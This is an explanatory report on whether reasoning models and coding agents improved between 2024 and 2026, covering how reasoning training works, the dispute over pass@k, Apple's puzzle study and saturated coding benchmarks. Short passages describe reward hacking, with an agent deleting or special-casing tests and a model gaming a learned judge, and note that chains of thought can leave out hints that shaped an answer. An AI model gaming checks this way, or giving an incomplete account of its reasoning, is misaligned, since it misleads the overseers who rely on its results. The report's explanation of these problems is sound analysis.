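# Have reasoning language models improved substantially since 2024? The evidence from coding

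## What are reasoning models and coding agents, and what is in dispute?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues, which lets it answer questions, translate, summarise and write software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Since September 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and have connected them to tools to make coding agents, which can carry out whole programming jobs. Observers disagree about how much difference this has made. Some find the models of 2026 not much better than those of a couple of years earlier. Others point to the new reasoning and to large projects that models have completed, such as a working C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor). Programming is a good test of the two views because a computer can check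 much of the work.

### Language models and reasoning models

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. After each prediction, the training program compares the guess with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and the conventions of programming languages because these help it predict text. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 this way and then fine-tuned it with human feedback, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In fine-tuning, people judged answers, and further training made the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or the details of its training, so outsiders have had to judge GPT-4 by its output.

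A reasoning model is a large language model (LLM) that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The idea began when researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a question improved the answer, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* (2025). Developers later trained models to write these steps without being asked, by rewarding them for correct results. The first such model was OpenAI's o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 uses its chain of thought to split hard steps into simpler ones, correct mistakes and try another approach when one fails.

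OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its flagship model at the time, which answers without such steps. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. In simulated contests from the programming site Codeforces, GPT-4o reached the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 reached the 89th. Human trainers who compared anonymous answers preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some ordinary-language tasks.

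The extra text takes time and money to produce because it uses inference compute, the computation needed to run a model rather than train it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which can run with or without reasoning, scored 71 with it and 55 without it on an index of several tests, but reasoning increased its output from 7.4 million tokens to 160 million. A chain of thought is also an incomplete record of how a model arrived at its answer. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that a hint in the question could lead a model to a particular answer without the model mentioning the hint in its written steps.

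Reasoning is no longer a separate product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presented a single system that answers some requests quickly and spends longer on others. By November 2026, reasoning could not be turned off in some leading models. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, reports that OpenAI's programming interface for the model rejects requests to set reasoning effort to none. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists thinking as always on for that model.

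### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, writes code and runs commands to complete a task. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. InfoQ (2026) described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a step from generating responses towards multi-step work in software, including installing and testing programs.

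A small repair shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a shop's website displays ten search results per page, but shows an empty last page whenever the number of results is a multiple of ten. The owner types a request to fix this, and the harness passes it to the model with a list of the available tools. The model writes a command to search the project for the code that counts pages. The harness runs the command and returns the relevant line, which divides the number of results by ten, drops the remainder and adds one. This correctly gives three pages for 21 results, but it also gives three for 20, leaving the third page empty.

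The model then writes a test, a few lines of code that call the page counter with 20 results and report a failure unless the answer is two. The harness runs the test, and it fails, which confirms the bug. The model changes the line to round up instead of adding one. The new test now passes, but an older test in the project fails. A search with no results should still produce one page, so that visitors see a "nothing found" message, but the changed code produces zero. The harness returns the error, the model adds a minimum of one page, and every test passes. The model then writes the owner a short note about what it changed.

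A chatbot without a harness might well have stopped at the first, faulty repair and left the owner to find the problem. Better results from a coding agent can therefore come from a better model, a better harness or both, which makes it harder to compare results between years. Even simple tools can raise a model's score. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* also reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7% with tools on a hard test covering 100 domains, more than three points above its score without them.

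### Benchmarks and automatic checks

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them. By September 2024 OpenAI considered two popular sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, useless for telling the best models apart. Much harder tests have since become saturated too. *GPT-5*, a results page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists a score of 22% for GPT-5 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score by any model is now 100%.

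Contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or answers are in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. It makes models look better than they are, whereas saturation hides real improvement. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2025) argued that developers also tune their models directly towards public tests, and that benchmark numbers were no longer trustworthy as a result. His main example was Meta's Llama 4, which scored extremely well on established benchmarks but disappointed users. Raschka still considered benchmarks useful as a minimum standard, because a low score reliably marks a weak model.

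Code is easier to check than most kinds of work. A computer can test the page counter in the example above in a fraction of a second by running it with 20 results and checking whether the answer is two, whereas an essay needs a human reader, and two readers may disagree. Automatic checking also makes code suitable for training, and Raschka names mathematics and code as the typical subjects for training with automatic rewards. It also makes it practical to try many answers and keep the ones that work. OpenAI tested a specially trained version of o1 on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. With 50 submissions per problem, the limit for human contestants, the model scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

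However, a test covers only what its author thought of. An agent could have made the website's tests pass by deleting the older test, or by adding a special rule for exactly 20 results. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for passing an automatic check without doing the intended task. OpenAI had already observed this in its safety tests of o1. Ordinary tests also do not measure whether another programmer can understand and maintain the code, which matters a good deal in paid work.

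### The models since 2023

Counted back from December 2026, "a couple of years ago" means late 2024. These are the main models on either side of that date:

- GPT-4: OpenAI announced it on 14 March 2023, as Capelouto (2023), in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, reported.
- GPT-4o: 13 May 2024, the date of OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024).
- o1: OpenAI released the preview on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI dates the full version to 17 December 2024.
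- GPT-5: 7 August 2025.
- Claude Opus 4.5: Anthropic released it on 24 November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*.
- Claude Opus 4.6: 5 February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*.
- Gemini 4: Google announced the first model of this generation, Argon, on 30 September 2026 in a post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, and opened it to everyone on 13 October.
- Claude Fable 5.2: 9 November 2026, the date of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).
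- GPT-6.2 Astra: 17 November 2026, as Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported.

The answer depends on the starting point, because a comparison that begins with GPT-4o includes the arrival of reasoning models, while one that begins with the full o1, released seven months later, does not. In early 2024, there was also some basis for the impression that progress had stalled. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's overall ranking for roughly a year, and the programmer Willison (2024), in *Hello GPT-4o*, did not consider its successor, GPT-4o, a huge leap in "intelligence". The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Frequent releases may make progress harder to notice, because each new model needs to improve only a little on the last.

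### Three claims about progress

People who argue about whether models have "really improved" often mean different things: how capable the models are, how fast they are improving, or how useful they are in real work.

The claim about level is that models can now do things that the models of late 2024 could not. It would be supported by tasks that the old models fail and the new ones complete under the same conditions. It would be weakened if the old models caught up when given a modern harness and as much inference compute, or if the new models' advantage disappeared on problems that could not have been in any model's training data.

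The claim about pace is that models improve faster than they used to. No single achievement can establish this, because it requires measurements on one scale over several years, with a steeper rise in the later part. One possible scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI statistically combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Another is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which researchers predict a model will succeed at a stated rate. A steady rise at the old rate would count against the claim, as would a speed-up that appeared on only one scale or for only one choice of tests.

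The claim about usefulness is that the gains show up in real work. It would gain support if programmers finished comparable jobs sooner with the newer models, if the people responsible for a project accepted the agents' code, or if clients were satisfied with work agents did alone. Evidence that checking and repairing the code takes up the time saved in writing it would weaken the claim.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. On the Epoch index, GPT-4o scores 128 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Someone who believed the slower rate had continued would still expect the best model to gain 12 points in two years, so they could agree that models do more than before but deny that progress has sped up.

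A model's usefulness also depends on more than its level of ability. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion Sol complained of unproductive loops, tasks that the models ended too soon and confusing answers, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but acknowledged room to improve the experience. A lower price can also make a model useful for more jobs without any new ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional workflows at less than a third of the cost, according to Rojas. For many businesses, the saving may matter more than the higher score.

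Those who see little change can point to the gap between tests and ordinary use. If developers train models on problems with checkable answers and then measure them on similar problems, scores will rise faster than the quality of the emails or business plans the models write. The trainers' lukewarm view of o1-preview on some language tasks and the disappointment with Llama 4 both fit this account. Sceptics can also cite a controversial paper in which researchers at Apple concluded that reasoning models fail at puzzles beyond a certain complexity, even when given the solution method. Such doubts were common enough by August 2025 that observers were watching GPT-5 for signs of rapid advance or a plateau, according to AP News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* (2025).

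Those who see a large change answer that the newest models finish work nobody would have given a chatbot in 2024. Anthropic lists software migrations that its engineers could not feasibly have done otherwise, and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude Fable 5.2 put into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. OpenAI went further when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Examples selected by a developer don't show how often its model fails, but this side can also point to outside measurements over longer periods. Using data to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years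 as over the two years before that.

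## What did training models to reason change?

Developers create reasoning models by adding a stage of training after pretraining. The method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, requires only problems whose answers a program can check, not worked solutions written by people. OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, so much of what outsiders know about the method comes from *DeepSeek-R1*, in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2025) described how it trained a similar model.

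### How the training works

In the example of the page counter from the shop's website, the model receives the problem and writes eight separate answers, each with its own chain of thought. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random from the likely candidates. A program then runs the code in each answer against a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. The cycle repeats with other problems.

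The size of each adjustment depends on how an answer compares with the others in its group. DeepSeek-AI used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each passing answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing answer has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one answer passes, its advantage is about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The advantage applies to the whole answer, including any mistakes that the chain of thought later corrects. Other parts of the formula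 limit how much the model can change in one step and how far it can drift from an earlier version.

DeepSeek-AI first applied this to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, more than five million answers in total. The rewards depended only on the final result and the format, not on the content of the reasoning. The answers still grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

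R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The developer therefore added examples of readable reasoning, further fine-tuning, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered general helpfulness to produce the released model, DeepSeek-R1. The developer put the computing cost of all this at $294,000, excluding pretraining.

The method depends on a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek-AI avoided using a second neural network to judge mathematics and code because the model could learn to raise its score without solving the problems better, which is called reward hacking. It used a neural network to judge helpfulness, and in one experiment the judge's scores kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell.

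### The first results, in 2024 and 2025

The large jumps from GPT-4o to o1 in September 2024 were the first public sign that this kind of training worked. However, OpenAI did not name the model that it had built o1 on, so the comparison with GPT-4o may include other improvements. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, allows a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, started from the same pretrained base, and DeepSeek-AI tested both:

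| Test | What it contains | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | Chinese high-school olympiad mathematics | 43.2% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming-contest problems | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces | Simulated contests, as a percentile of human competitors | 58.7 | 96.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real faults in existing software projects | 42.0% | 49.2% |
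| Aider-Polyglot | Programming tasks in several languages | 49.6% | 53.3% |

Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The LiveCodeBench problems date from August 2024 to January 2025, after the July 2024 cutoff of the base model's training data, and R1 solved nearly twice as many of them as V3. DeepSeek-AI also removed texts that shared ten consecutive words with a test question, although it acknowledged this would miss paraphrases.

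The last two rows matter more for programmers, and as of January 2025 the gains there were small compared with those on contest problems. Contest problems are short and self-contained, so a computer can check an answer quickly. Running the tests of a real software project takes much longer, which slows down training that needs millions of attempts. DeepSeek-AI gave this as its reason for doing little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and it expected later versions to improve.

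### Buying accuracy with longer answers

Training models to reason also let developers raise accuracy by having the model write for longer. OpenAI found that o1's AIME score rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. Its charts show computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount, so steady gains require ever larger increases in computation. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score from 74% to 83%. Choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

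The same approach did little for GPT-4o, which reached only 13.4% even with voting over 64 answers. More computation helped mainly models that had already learned to use it. Length and accuracy also rose together during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. When the developer doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens late in the run, answer length and accuracy both jumped. Longer answers take more computation, and some of the extra text is wasted. DeepSeek-AI reported that R1 still reasoned excessively about simple questions.

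Writing out intermediate steps helps because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tested how well models do without this writing by giving them easy mathematics problems and requiring an immediate answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, meaning it solved half of the problems that would take a person that long.

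For comparison, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of around 110 minutes. That is about thirty times as long, even though o3 is an older model. Written reasoning cannot explain the whole gap, because the methods and tasks also differed. METR used software tasks and timed human experts, whereas Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 itself estimate how long a typical AIME contestant would need. On programming tasks, an agent can also run its code and correct it.

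Greenblatt also found that the horizon without written reasoning had doubled about every nine months. The underlying models were therefore improving too, and chains of thought account for only part of the progress. He had earlier found that repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improved immediate answers, which suggests that some of the benefit of extra text comes from the additional processing rather than its content.

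### Does training add abilities or make old ones more reliable?

The training can only reward answers that the model already produces at least occasionally, so one objection is that the base model may have been able to solve these problems already, and training only made it do so more often. DeepSeek-AI's own account is consistent with this. Its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek-AI concluded that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

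Researchers test the objection with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if pass@1 is 1%, pass@256 is about 92%.

A trained model can therefore outperform its base model on the first attempt but solve fewer problems when both get many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 30% and the base model 5.5%. If each model gets 256 attempts per problem and needs only one success, the base model averages about 96%, and the trained model cannot exceed 50%.

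*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. The researchers, mostly at Tsinghua University, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the original models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The team found the same trend in coding.

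Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores in mathematics, where a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of math problems. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of its 25 solved problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test. They also found that the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers, so it could plausibly have written them itself. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems that a model could solve.

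*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which checks the chain of thought as well as the answer. The objection to scoring answers alone is reasonable for some mathematics results but weaker for code, and the hand-checked examples above show little difference between the models.

Another reply is that the training was too short. Yue and colleagues had suggested that more training might change the result. One of their coding models was trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, argued that prolonged training unlocks more diverse reasoning. But longer training alone may not be enough. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256,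 the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, kept falling.

Research in 2026 has partly reconciled these results. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked results on individual problems instead of the average. During training, models became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, including problems from a test that was not part of the training data. They also stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Pass@256 can therefore stay flat or fall even when a model gains new abilities. Training only on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 on difficult tests above the base model's level.

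The losses can matter in practice. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts are worth making on the problems a model solves only occasionally. A coding agent with a good test suite can make many attempts and keep the one that works, but only if the model still sometimes produces a right answer. The study tested a training method that preserves the model's ability to solve such problems, and most of the method's advantage came from preventing these losses.

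Some evidence also comes from inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. Most of the features the researchers tracked already existed in the base model and only became stronger. New features are suggestive, but they do not by themselves show that a model can solve a new kind of problem.

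*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) may be the most useful contribution, because it argues that the two sides are closer than they seem. It starts from the fact that a long solution fails if any of its steps fails. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the job about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time. It can now do a job that it practically never completed before, without having learned any new step. Long programming jobs have this structure, though the numbers are only illustrative because real agents can go back and repair mistakes.

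Researchers have not settled whether the training creates wholly new skills. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites evidence that models learn to combine skills from pretraining, but considers the rest of the question unclear. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the answer depends on how close a problem is to what the base model can already do. On familiar problems, training mostly improves reliability. Near the limit of the model's ability, it may produce new behaviour. If the model never solves a problem, the training has no success to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems, called a curriculum, can extend that limit.

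For someone who wants working code, reliability is itself a large improvement, because few users will request 256 versions of a program and test them all. The correct programs among a base model's many attempts help only users who can easily identify them.

### Apple's puzzles

Apple researchers raised a different criticism in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without reasoning at the same token budget. Results were similar on the older MATH-500 problems, but reasoning gave a growing advantage on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap could have grown because the newer problems were harder or because the older tests were contaminated. Because they suspected contamination in familiar mathematics tests, the researchers turned to puzzles, whose difficulty they could raise in small steps without changing the rules.

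"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of pieces, and in Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked each one.

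On easy puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as or better than reasoning models, which included DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On hard ones, both kinds solved almost none. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less as they approached that point, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't help.

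*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on the design of Apple's experiment. Its strongest point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so Apple had marked models as failing for not solving an impossible puzzle. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short on purpose, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a program that prints the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, although he ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

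In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the largest towers but defended the main result. With eight disks, the model typically made its first wrong move around the 40th of 255, long before it could have run out of tokens. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, the full solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The team suggested that such examples may be rare on the web, and so in the training data.

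Two independent studies support parts of each case. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably handled as many as 100 pairs with a four-person boat and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. On the Tower of Hanoi, however, it still struggled at around eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports another Tower of Hanoi test in which no answer hit the token limit, so running out of tokens was not the main cause of failure there either.

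These models, which date from the first half of 2025, did therefore fail on the Tower of Hanoi, but the results on large River Crossing puzzles were not evidence of anything. It is less clear how much the Tower of Hanoi failure matters for programming. Apple's team excluded tools because it wanted to test reasoning alone, and it pointed out that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one proves little. But a programmer would write the program rather than list 255 moves by hand. A coding agent can do the same, and its harness can run the program and report the first illegal move.

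## How do the models of 2026 compare with earlier ones on the same tests?

An old test can give the impression that progress has stopped. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from astronomy to international law. OpenAI's models gained little on it after GPT-4, which reached 86.4%: GPT-4o managed 88.7% and, in 2025, GPT-4.1 managed 90.2%, as Lee recounted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would itself be suspicious. A useful comparison needs a test that has stayed the same and that early models mostly failed. Five tests come close to this:

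| Test | Early result | Later result | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8%, best model in the January 2025 paper | 74.2%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Only the later model had tools |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8%, as above | 59.0%, Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Neither model had tools |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, o3, May 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Computing budgets differ |
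| ARC-AGI-2, prize competition | 24.03%, winner in 2025 | 91.25%, winner in 2026 | Hidden puzzles, no internet access |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50%, Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 70.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Later score is for the standard harness; 100% with OpenAI's memory features |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0%, DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 95.5%, Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Harnesses differ; known contamination |
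| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3%, best model, autumn 2025 | 80.3%, best model, June 2026 | Public tasks, about 30% of them faulty |

The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos 5 has the same base model as Claude Fable 5 but fewer safety restrictions, and that only selected partners can use it. Newer models complete a higher percentage of the same tasks, but the difference in percentages may not measure how much the models have improved.

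### Exam questions and unfamiliar puzzles

Humanity's Last Exam contains difficult questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) and reported a best score of 8%. Lee gives a higher starting point, 13.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini, and puts the best score in April 2026 at 44.7%. By November, Anthropic listed 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, both with tools.

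Tools make the comparison with 2025 less fair because they can include web search, which might find a question together with its published answer. Developers' results collected in R&D World (2026) show roughly how much tools help. In June 2026, they raised Mythos 5 from 59.0% to 64.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 from 49.8% to 57.9% and GPT-5.5 from 41.4% to 52.2%. A gain of five to eleven points explains only a small part of a 66-point rise. Fable 5.2 also came first in outside testing. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it ahead of second-placed GPT-6.2 Astra on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam.

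Exam questions test knowledge, and a model may have learned the answers in training. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that need very little knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. At the launch in March 2025, ordinary language models scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits, although at least two people had solved each puzzle, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2025). In May 2025, o3 scored 3%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) by Chollet and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. These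 tests did not hold the computing budget constant, so some of the gain may come from letting models reason for longer.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the goal by experimenting, then reach it. The score takes into account how many actions the player needs compared with people, so random attempts earn little. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. R&D World reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result, at 0.50%.

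Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with the "provider adapter". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations to fit in its working memory. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize set that human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles.

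OpenAI put the higher figure in its launch announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on a score that fell by 37 points in the benchmark's own software. The standard score is better for comparing models because every model gets the same minimal interface, though the adapter score is closer to what a customer would get from OpenAI's full product. The gap is even wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% on the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the standard harness at 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%.

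Better memory would presumably have helped the models of early 2026 too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six once it could keep its reasoning. If the same settings had tripled the best score from March, it would still have been only 1.5%, so most of the improvement since then must have come from the models.

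ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a step change in capability but did not consider it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that much real work lacks. The run on the standard harness cost $26,098, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Repairing real software: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has been the best-known test of coding agents. Each task is based on a real fault reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and a copy of the project from before the repair, and has to fix the fault. The graders then run two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second set passes on the original code and should still pass afterward, to check that the repair broke nothing else. For the shop's page counter,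 the first set would check that 20 results produce two pages, and the second that a search with no results still produces one page.

Researchers at Princeton University created SWE-bench in 2023. Some of its tasks were impossible because the bug report left out necessary details or the tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI therefore had software engineers examine 1,699 tasks, with three engineers for each, and kept 500, which it released in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024).

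Scores rose from DeepSeek-V3's 42% at the end of 2024 to a best of 74.9% by August 2025. The best score then rose only to 80.9% over the next six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test caused the slowdown. R&D World lists higher scores since then, with 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Mythos 5, all from the first half of 2026. These figures come mostly from the developers, who used their own harnesses. Epoch AI, an outside tester, significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026 (*SWE-bench Verified*), so its results are not fully comparable over time either. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed".

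OpenAI gave two reasons for abandoning the test in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first was that many of the remaining tasks were unfair. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs that the original programmer had fixed together, but the model received a description of only one.

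The second reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models for up to 15 turns per task, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly from a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the report and the repair when given only a task's ID. Such memorized details can let a model pass an unfair task. For example, one set of hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned that the project had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

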